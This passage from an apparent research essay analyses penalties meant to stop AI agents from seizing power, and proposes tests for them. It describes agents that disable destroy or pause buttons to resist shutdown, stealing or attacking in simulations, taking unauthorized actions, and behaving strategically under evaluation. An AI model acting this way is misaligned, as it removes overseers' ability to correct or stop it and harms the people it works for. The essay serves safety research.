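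*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that a formal right to overrule an agent isn't enough to prevent domination. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. When an AI is far more capable than its overseers, the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, so redesigning the institutions around it may not help.

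### An AI that learns more than it can teach

An agent can gain this kind of power even if its only objective is to increase people's power. In an example by Heitzig and Potham, such an AI does research and tells people its findings, but only the AI can understand some of them. Those findings are directly useful only to the AI, so it may gain more power than the people it is trying to help.

Suppose the AI makes ten findings, each of which lets whoever understands it attain one new goal, and the human understands four. The human can now attain seven goals instead of three, and the AI eleven instead of one. On Heitzig and Potham's metric, human power rises from 1.58 to 2.81 bits. The metric leaves out the AI's gain because it adds up only humans' power.

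In a footnote added to the 2026 version of their paper, Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people gain power along with it. This view has some merit. Patients benefit from drugs whose chemistry they don't understand, and few of them would be better off if their doctors knew less. An AI that really aims to increase human power would use its extra knowledge for that purpose.

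But the second point assumes that the AI has the right objective, and people want protection mainly in case it doesn't. If the metric misses some aspect of power, as Heitzig and Potham expect, the mistake does more damage when the AI can attain eleven goals than when it can attain one. Somebody could also steal or retrain the AI, and would then control everything it had learned. If the AI and the human come to want incompatible things, whether the human can still attain their seven goals depends on which of its eleven the AI pursues.

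Oberman measures a person's power as the value they can guarantee no matter what an adviser says, and he presents this as a version of Pettit's idea. By this measure, a person's power can fall even as they attain more goals in practice. The footnote seems right about findings that give the AI no power over people, such as a proof about prime numbers that only the AI can follow, but wrong about findings that would help the AI resist correction.

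### Pause and destroy buttons

Crediting people with the options an AI gives them also makes the AI worth protecting. Heitzig and Potham show this in Proposition 10, where a human has y bits of power while the AI is helping and only x bits while it is paused or destroyed. The AI controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work. Each working button gives the human one more bit, since pressing it and not pressing it count as two attainable goals. The AI assumes that at each step the human will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

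For most values of these numbers, the AI leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A pause costs the human the AI's help for a while, but destruction costs it for good. When x and y are large, the AI prefers a working pause button to none at all if

p × γ × (y − x) < 1

and it prefers to have the destroy button working as well only if

q × γ × (1 + (y − x) × (1 − γp)) < 1 − γ

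Heitzig and Potham calculated the results for y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99. The AI enables only the pause button if p is below about 1/11, unless q is negligible. If p is 5%, the second formula allows a working destroy button only if q is below about 0.1%.

The AI would disable the destroy button even if it were no use to anyone. If we set y equal to x to represent this case, the second formula still limits q to about 1%, because destroying the AI ends the human's choice about whether to pause or destroy it, and the metric counts that as a loss too.

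The result about pausing may be less reassuring than the figure of 1/11 suggests. In the proof, Heitzig and Potham raise the number of bits to a negative power, whereas in their definition of aggregate power the bits are an exponent of 2. If we redo the comparison with their definition, and with ξ and η equal to 1, the AI keeps the pause button working only if

p × γ < 1 / (R − 1)

Here R is the number of goals the human can be sure of achieving with the AI's help, divided by the number without it. An AI that doubles that number always allows a pause. An AI that multiplies it by eleven allows a pause as long as the human pauses in no more than about one step in ten. Ten bits of help, as in Heitzig and Potham's example, make R equal to 1,024, and the limit falls to about one step in a thousand. The more options the AI has created, the less pausing it tolerates. The 2025 paper also warns that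 an AI which considers itself very empowering might even disable its pause button.

A penalty on human losses can have this effect too, if its baseline includes whatever the agent has given people. Suppose the agent keeps tools 5 and 6 and does both jobs for the human on request. If it obeys an order to shut down, the human can reach two fewer goals than if it kept running, so the penalty discourages obedience. The designer could exempt losses that follow from the human's order or, much as in Carey and Everitt's caution condition, count only the options the human would still have after the agent shut down.

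Heitzig and Potham suggest two remedies in an appendix. One is to have the AI assume that it might break down at any step. With γ = 0.95 and a 10% chance per step of permanent breakdown, a tool the AI lends out is worth about 6.9 steps of use, while a tool the human owns is worth 20, so the AI has a reason to hand tools over. The other is to have the AI assume that it might become corrupted, after which the calculation counts human power as bad instead of good. Keeping a master key then looks risky to the AI even if it has no plans to use it. Heitzig and Potham don't work out how either assumption would change Proposition 10, although a button that destroys a corrupted AI would presumably be worth keeping.

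### Power over others

The master key and the paint sprayer add equally to the number of goals the agent can attain, so a designer who wants to treat them differently needs to measure what the agent could do to people. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, propose such a measure for teams of AI agents. Agent j's power over agent i is the damage that j could do to i's reward by turning against it for a single step:

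power of j over i = (i's expected reward if j acts as usual) − (i's expected reward if j takes the worst action for i now, then acts as usual)

j's power over i depends only on how j's possible actions differ in their effect on i. If everything j could do would make i lose 10, then j has no power over i, because i loses 10 whatever j does.

Each agent then tries to maximize its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, added up over all steps. With more than one teammate, Li and Dennis average this power across them. In one of their examples, a player can choose a safe move that earns 2 or a risky move that earns 3 but lets the opponent cut that reward to 0. The risky move is worth 3 − 3λ, so the player chooses the safe one when λ is above 1/3.

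Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every situation, including those that arise only after someone has turned hostile. If it applied only at the start, an agent that had just been attacked would have no further reason to be careful and would go back to relying on its teammates.

Li and Dennis prove that maximizing the new objective, which penalizes power, is equivalent to playing a modified game in which, with probability λ, an adversary takes over a teammate for one step. They use this to show that there is always a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

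The first training method, sample-based power regularization (SBPR), imitates the modified game. At each training step, it has a small probability of replacing a teammate's action with one that harms the learner. The second, power regularization via intrinsic motivation (PRIM), estimates the teammate's power at every step and subtracts λ times that estimate from the learner's reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can return to the same moment and try a different action.

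Li and Dennis tested both in a version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks make soup from either three onions or three tomatoes, and each cook can reach only one of the ingredients. They share a pot nearby, and each also has a private pot farther away. They do best, with nine soups, if one uses the shared pot and the other a private one. But the cook with the private pot can then spoil the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can spoil the other's. In a second version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion that subtracts 100,000 points from the score. The table gives averages over five training runs.

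| Version and training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Soup, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

With PRIM, the cooks gave up about 10% of their reward and avoided nearly all the risk of an explosion. SBPR worked in the ordinary kitchen but not in the explosive one, where λ was only 0.0001, so a learner hardly ever met a hostile teammate during training. The experiments are small, and both cooks always had the same reward, so they don't show how the method works when agents have different goals.

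Li and Dennis's agents avoid putting themselves in others' power. A designer could reverse this and penalize the AI for having power over the human. The penalty's effect in the workshop depends on what the new tools can do, which the example has not yet specified. The table shows the largest number of goals the human could lose through one hostile act, under three assumptions about the tools.

| What the agent could do in one act | Before inventing | Withheld invention | Shared, human owns copies | Shared, agent lends the tools |
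|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop lending its tools, and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Take any two of the human's tools | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Use tool 5 to empty the human's tool cabinet | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In the first row, a charge on increases in power over the human lets the agent keep its invention but discourages lending it, because the human would come to depend on it. In the second row, the agent could already take two tools before it invented anything, so no invention increases its power over the human. The charge for the human's losses would have to deter the theft itself.

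The result in the third row is awkward. Sharing the invention gives the agent more power over the human than withholding it does, because the human then has more to lose. Sharing helps only if the human can use the new tools in self-defence. If tool 5 also let its owner secure the cabinet, the 5 would fall to 0.

Lending appears safer than giving in the third row because the measure allows only one hostile act. With two acts, the agent could empty the cabinet and stop lending, and the human would lose all five goals. An agent that needs one step to unlock the cabinet and another to empty it would appear to have no power. Li and Dennis leave longer attacks to future work, but the delayed capture that makes withheld inventions dangerous probably takes more than one act.

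### Charging for losses and limiting the AI

A charge for human losses blocks the seizure and misses the build-up before it, so the natural combination adds a limit on the AI's power:

penalty = λ × (human's losses) + μ × (AI's gain)

The AI's gain could mean the increase in its own attainable goals or in its lead over the human. The table gives both, measuring the human's losses from the tools they hold today and counting any fall in the AI's lead as zero. The last two rows add the AI that makes ten findings, of which the human understands four, and an agent that makes tools 5 and 6, gives both to the human and keeps no copy.

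| What the agent does | Human's losses | AI's own gain | AI's gain relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared invention | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Withheld invention | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Displacing invention | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pre-emptive invention | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten findings, four of them understood | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Tools given away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose again that each act is worth 1 to the agent's task. If the second term penalizes the AI's own gain, μ has to exceed 0.5 to block the withheld invention, but any such value also blocks the shared invention. This brings back the main fault of attainable utility preservation. The agent can still make physical tools and give them away, but this doesn't work for algorithms, because an agent that has worked one out can't easily give up knowing it.

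Penalizing the AI's lead works much better. With λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.6, the penalty is 3 for the seizure, 1.2 for the withheld and pre-emptive inventions, 0.9 for the displacing invention and 0 for the shared one. So it permits the displacing and shared inventions and blocks the rest. A designer who wants to forbid displacement can raise λ above 0.4. The loss term also fixes a weakness of the competitive part, which on its own let the agent break one of its own tools and one of the human's without penalty.

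However, the same settings put a penalty of 3.6 on the ten findings, even though the human gains four goals and loses none. The agent would do the research only if it were worth more than 3.6 to the task, or if it could somehow avoid learning the six findings that people can't follow. The penalty also blocks improvements in skills that people have no use for, such as a faster way for the agent to check its own work. And it would stop an agent from withholding information that nobody should publish, such as the design of a dangerous virus.

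The agent could offset its lead by giving the human trivial options. If it added six flavours of lemonade to the human's options, its lead after the ten findings would be no greater than before, and the penalty would be zero. A limit on relative power therefore depends on how the designer weights options, as does a comparison of winners and losers.

Penalizing power over the human avoids some of this. Under the first assumption in the previous section's table, withholding a paint sprayer or a faster way to check proofs incurs no penalty, while withholding a master key incurs a penalty of 3μ. For a designer mainly worried about seizure, this seems the best second term, provided somebody can predict the worst use of a new tool. If nobody can, penalizing the AI's lead over the human is a cruder substitute that errs on the side of blocking.

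Heitzig and Potham mention another combination, in which the AI helps its user but may take only actions after which long-term human power is expected to be at least as high as if that power stayed at its present level. This sets a minimum for human power without limiting the AI's. The rule allows the withheld invention unless the model predicts the seizure that follows.

Any ceiling also has to be enforced for as long as the AI runs. Oberman proves that checking an adviser's influence once, at deployment, gives no useful limit on what a person might lose later, because the adviser's own messages later raise that influence. A cap that the adviser can't change limits the loss in what the person can guarantee from then on to at most cap / (1 − γ)². With a cap of 1% and γ = 0.95, the loss is at most 4 out of a possible 20. But the cap doesn't restore anything the adviser has already steered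 out of reach. In one of Oberman's examples, even a tightly capped adviser eventually steers the person into a bad state that nobody can leave.

### What sharing would have to mean

A designer could permit inventions on the condition that people can use them, instead of limiting the AI's power. The simplest version requires the AI to publish a complete description where people can find it, which is fairly easy for a measure to check. But the findings that only the AI understands would also meet this requirement, as would a blueprint for tool 5 that calls for parts only the AI can make.

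A stricter condition is that people must be able to make and operate the invention themselves. The measure must then detect what actual people can do with their own skills and equipment, which again requires a model of human ability. The agent's assurance that its instructions are clear is poor evidence of that ability, and so is a demonstration in which the agent helps. If the invention is dangerous, the designer could require the agent to give it to a few responsible people instead of the public, and to keep no working copy.

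The strictest condition is that people must still have the new options if the AI stops. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) cites sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory that A's power over B grows with B's dependence on what A controls and shrinks as B's alternatives increase. A measure would therefore have to detect alternatives to the AI's tools as well as the tools themselves. For instance, an assistant that has kept someone's records for years has more power over that person if they can't move the records to another provider.

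*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may have legal authority over an AI and access to its off switch, yet still find it hard to switch the system off because it has no other way to keep its services going. It recommends independent fallback systems, people who retain the relevant expertise, and tested transitions. Dependence on an AI matters even if the AI isn't hostile. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the top objective of shutting itself down, and describes a scenario in which it fails to do so for a long time, people come to depend on it completely, and it then succeeds.

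An invention can also pass the test at first and fail it later. In simulations for *The enrichment paradox* (2026), human skill fell to 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a highly capable AI was always available. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, skill settled at 0.346, because people had to practise. The benefit ranged from 1.2-fold to 11-fold depending on the model's settings, and it hasn't been shown here in real workers. If the effect is real, a single test on the day of sharing isn't enough. The designer would have to switch the AI off regularly and count what people can still do, which would also help people keep those skills. People would lose the AI's help during each test, so a penalty that counts temporary losses would need an exception for these tests.

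## Testing a penalty before relying on it

The workshop scores come from arithmetic on a case with six tools. An agent that learns by trial and error may behave differently, because it has to estimate its attainable utilities and may find plans its designer overlooked. Researchers have tested impact measures on learning agents for years, mostly in small simulated worlds, and more recently have begun counting the side effects of language-model agents.

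### The 2019 gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time or stands still. In four of them the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth, for saving a vase. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. Each world had one possible harmful side effect, and an agent that caused it lost 2 points from a score hidden from it.

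| World | Task | What counts as failure | Versions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach the goal past a crate | Pushing the crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Damage | Reach the goal past a pacing human | Bumping into the human | No penalty |
| Correction | Reach the goal before a shutdown | Disabling the off switch | No penalty, relative reachability, AUP with losses only, AUP compared with the first state, AUP without a model of the world |
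| Offset | Save a vase from the end of a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt | Relative reachability, AUP compared with never having acted |
| Interference | Reach the goal near a moving pallet | Stopping the pallet on its way to a human | AUP compared with the first state |

The full version of AUP, which penalized gains and losses and looked several steps ahead, passed in all five worlds. The agent with no penalty passed in Offset and Interference, so those two worlds test for faults that a penalty introduces. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is to earn nothing and be shut down.

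The penalty strength λ was 0.67 by default. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task in the worlds with a goal square, because reaching the goal ended the episode and every auxiliary ability with it. The penalty for doing so was λ, which was more than the reward of 1. In Options, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate, although none of them was about crates.

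None of the five agents could make anything. Two of the worlds include a human, but that human only paces or waits for a delivery. Stopping the pallet comes closest to taking something from a person, but the agent gets no use out of the pallet. AUP's perfect record is therefore evidence that it prevents resistance to shutdown and some accidents, but it provides no evidence about theft or invention.

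### SafeLife and the creation of patterns

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. In creation tasks the agent earns three points for each new living cell on a blue square, and in removal tasks it earns one point for each red cell it removes. It earns nothing for the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been if the agent had never acted.

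Wainwright and Eckersley tried a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. In creation tasks on a static board, raising λ from 0 to 2 cut damage to the green patterns from 0.35 to 0.13 of the possible maximum, but the share of the task completed also fell, from 0.48 to 0.27. The penalty did worse on boards with random growth. In removal tasks on those boards, a λ of 0.5 raised the disturbance to randomly growing yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the board as it had been.

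This penalty exempted the squares where the agent was supposed to build. The designers had in effect listed the permitted creations, and nobody can list an invention they haven't thought of.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP in SafeLife without such an exemption. They trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into one number, and raising that number was the only auxiliary goal. The penalty therefore protected only the agent's ability to raise it. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

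| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Somewhat higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

Three of the four tasks required the agent to create something, and in two of those it earned more with the penalty than without it. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. The results were sensitive to the randomly generated levels, and the agents faced the same levels in testing as in training. In a separate set of runs on the easiest creation task, AUP earned 98% of the reward and caused just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the table.

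This is the best experimental evidence that AUP can leave an agent free to make things, but the agent's creations in SafeLife are not option creation. An agent that can already place living cells gains little new ability by placing some. An appendix to the same paper gives a reason to expect a light penalty. Suppose an agent can go from one situation to another and back, with neither trip taking more than k steps, and an auxiliary goal is worth between 0 and 1 per step. Its attainable utility for that goal then differs between the two situations by at most

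(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97, as in these experiments, and k = 1, the limit is 1 out of a possible 33, so the agent is penalized very little for a change it can undo and redo at will. The same limit applies to a theft if the agent can return the tool and take it again at will, which is another form of the open opportunity problem.

The success with one auxiliary goal may not carry over either. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern lowers an agent's ability to achieve many goals, so almost any one of them would reveal the damage. In the workshop, though, each goal has its own tool. If the designer picked one of the six goals at random, there would be a one-third chance of penalizing only the seizure, a one-third chance of penalizing all the inventions but not the seizure, and a one-third chance of penalizing nothing. Using more goals may not solve this, because AUP did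 poorly in SafeLife with more than two auxiliary goals, for reasons that Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Most agents in use today are language models that call software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of these agents at evaluation time. They count the harm after an agent has acted, or have a second model simulate the tools so that a risky action does no damage.

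*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. A fixed rule checks the record of each run to determine whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it did anything the user hadn't authorized, such as changing the wrong entry or writing to the wrong person. Eleven models attempted every task. They took an unauthorized action in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. When the request was ambiguous, the rate was 38.8%.

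The benchmark uses permission as its baseline, which has an advantage over attainable utility because nobody has to estimate what a calendar's owner could do with it. But permission applies most easily to objects that already exist. An agent that writes a new program within its permissions and then keeps it from everyone else hasn't broken any permission rule.

*HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether a language-model agent will give something up to avoid killing animals that are in its way. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. SafeLife records whether an agent destroys something, while *HarvestBench* also records what the agent would give up to avoid doing so. That is close to what a designer needs to know about a penalty, which has to outweigh whatever the agent gains from a theft.

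Overman and Bayati also tested their penalty, the most direct descendant of AUP in this group, in text adventures with labels for harms such as stealing. In one game, with a target of 15%, it cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps without reducing reward. This result was helped by a person having put stealing on the list of harms beforehand.

### Worlds with making or taking

Testing whether a penalty can distinguish option creation from option capture requires a world where both are possible. The agent must be able to make something that opens up new goals, other parties must already be using things the agent can take, and the tester must be able to count what each party can attain. Several multi-agent worlds meet some of these requirements.

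*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents move around a grid, use up energy at every step and die when it runs out. An agent can give energy to a neighbour, kill the neighbour and steal its energy, or reproduce, but it can't make a tool. When two agents started side by side with little energy and no other source of it, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3%. A prompt that framed the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attacks to 16.7%. All of these models are now old, and there were probably very few trials, since every percentage in the comparison is a multiple of one sixth.

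*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) presents Craftax-MA, a survival game in which agents gather materials, make tools and other equipment, and compete for resources. As the number of agents rose, they collected less food, water and stone, which Al Omari and colleagues attribute partly to competition. The agents were competing for things that nobody owned yet, like Nozick's water hole.

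A cooperative version called Craftax-Coop adds trade, in which one player asks for something and another gives it. Players can trade only raw materials, food and water. Only one kind of player can make a pickaxe and can't give it to anyone else, so the game rules out the simplest kind of shared invention. Players can hurt each other but have little reason to, because they all receive the same reward.

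Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, extended Craftax-Coop into a world called ALEM and tested 13 language models there. Its rewards are individual by default, which gives players more reason to compete. Its list of achievements would also make a convenient set of auxiliary goals. But Tessera and colleagues use "open-ended" to mean a large but finite set of goals, so players can't invent anything outside the rules. The models also averaged only about 6% of the maximum score. If an agent rarely crafts anything, a tester can't learn much from whether a penalty discourages crafting.

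*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world that comes closer to real invention. Language-model agents with limited lifespans gather and exchange energy, and they write texts that later agents can build on after the writers die. Nobody lists the possible texts in advance. A separate AI system reads the records and describes the agents, their groups and what they wrote. To test a penalty in this world, somebody would have to add a count of what each agent could attain before and after an act.

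None of these worlds was built to compare the two ways of gaining power, nor were the bystander grids in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. A designer who wants that comparison will have to build a test, and could start with the workshop because it is small.

### The scores to check first

The first step is to simulate the five acts and score them with the penalty's own code. No agent needs training yet. If every opportunity expires at once and each goal has equal weight, the scores should match this table.

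| Penalty | Seizure | Shared invention | Withheld invention | Displacing invention | Pre-emptive invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, all six goals | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AUP, the four old goals | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent's own losses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human losses, from present holdings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human losses, from the future without the AI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

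AUP with all six goals can't tell the acts apart. With the four old goals it gets both clear cases right, but it doesn't count the human's loss of goal 1 or anything the agent might do with tools it keeps. The penalty on the agent's own losses permits every act, including the seizure.

Both penalties on human losses give the right result in the clear cases and detect the displacement, but only the one based on a forecast detects the pre-emptive invention. Neither penalizes the withheld invention, so a designer who wants to discourage withholding has to add a second term and test that too.

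Next, the tester trains an agent under the penalty and offers it one act at a time, with doing nothing as the alternative. The tester raises the act's value to the task from zero until the agent begins to choose it. If the agent estimates everything correctly, it switches at λ times the act's score in the table. With λ = 0.6 and the penalty on losses from present holdings, the agent should displace the human's tool once doing so is worth more than 0.6, and seize two tools once that is worth more than 1.2. If the code gave the right score but the agent starts stealing when the act is worth only 0.3, the fault is probably in what the agent has learned.

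A test of a penalty needs two controls. An agent without the penalty should make the seizure, because otherwise a penalized agent's restraint is not evidence that the penalty works. The task must also be possible without the seizure. Wainwright and Eckersley ensured this in SafeLife by opening the exit once an agent had done half its task, so that it could skip any part that required damage.

### Harder versions of the same cases

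The next tests give the agent repeated opportunities to take things from the human. One leaves the seizure available at every step, which shrinks AUP's penalty to almost nothing. Another replaces one large theft with twenty small ones. A third tests any margin for small losses by letting the agent borrow tool 2 for slightly longer each week, until the human never has it.

These runs also have to continue after the agent finishes its task. The gridworld episodes stopped at the goal, but the harm from withheld tools may come much later. The tester can let the agent invent tools 5 and 6, make the human's tools more valuable to the agent, and observe it for another hundred steps.

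The test with several people should include a transfer. Suppose the agent takes tool 2 from Ana and gives it to Ben, who had no such tool. If the penalty adds up everyone's changes before checking for a loss, the total is zero and the theft goes unpenalized. If it counts each person's losses separately, the score is 1. The tester should then increase the number of people who gain while one person loses, to find how many small benefits lead the agent to accept the loss.

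Unlisted goals test whether the penalty protects options the designer forgot. Suppose the human also uses tool 3, a screwdriver, to open tins of paint, and this use isn't on the list. The agent swaps it for a plastic one that turns screws equally well but snaps on a paint tin. The penalty is zero because the human can still attain goal 3, even though the tool no longer opens paint tins. The tester should choose such goals independently and reveal them only after the designer has finalized the penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley insisted on a similar separation in SafeLife. Singling out green cells in the training penalty would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to see whether an agent could avoid damage that nobody had described to it.

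### What each failure looks like

It is easy to notice that an agent does nothing, but harder to tell why. In SafeLife, AUP agents became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. But Wainwright and Eckersley point out that an agent may also run out of time because it is inept. To check whether the penalty is responsible, the tester can set λ to zero and see whether the agent completes the task. If it does, the tester can raise λ again in small steps and note which acts the agent gives up first. Under AUP with six goals, the agent should give up the seizure and an equally useful shared invention at the same point, and adjusting λ further won't separate them.

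An agent that steals in small steps gets a long series of low penalties, but people end up with much less than they had at the start. A tester who looks only at the highest penalty in each run will miss this. It helps to compare the total penalty with the penalty for taking the same tools all at once. If the total is much lower, the agent has an incentive to steal gradually.

If the penalty lets gains cancel losses, the agent may create trivial options to offset the loss from a theft. The tester would see new flavours of lemonade that hardly anyone chooses appear around the time a tool disappears. To confirm the cause, the tester can remove the agent's ability to make lemonade and repeat the run. If the thefts stop, the lemonade was offsetting them. This shouldn't happen under either of the penalties on human losses in the table, because both count every gain as zero.

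An agent that invents tools and withholds them from people may add to its own tools without changing the human's, while the penalty stays at zero. The tester therefore has to record the agent's abilities even when the penalty doesn't measure them, and check what people can do with the new tools once the agent is off. One run should include an invention that is too dangerous to share, to test whether a remedy for withholding forces the agent to release it.

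With language-model agents, the tester also has to vary how they describe the situation. GPT-4o attacked far less often when the prompt presented the simulation as a game, and a penalty tested only under that prompt would have looked much more effective than it was. *HarvestBench* warns that models can often tell when someone is evaluating them and may then behave strategically. The tester should therefore also present the workshop cases as ordinary office work, with shared files and accounts in place of tools, and without any hint that the test is about theft.
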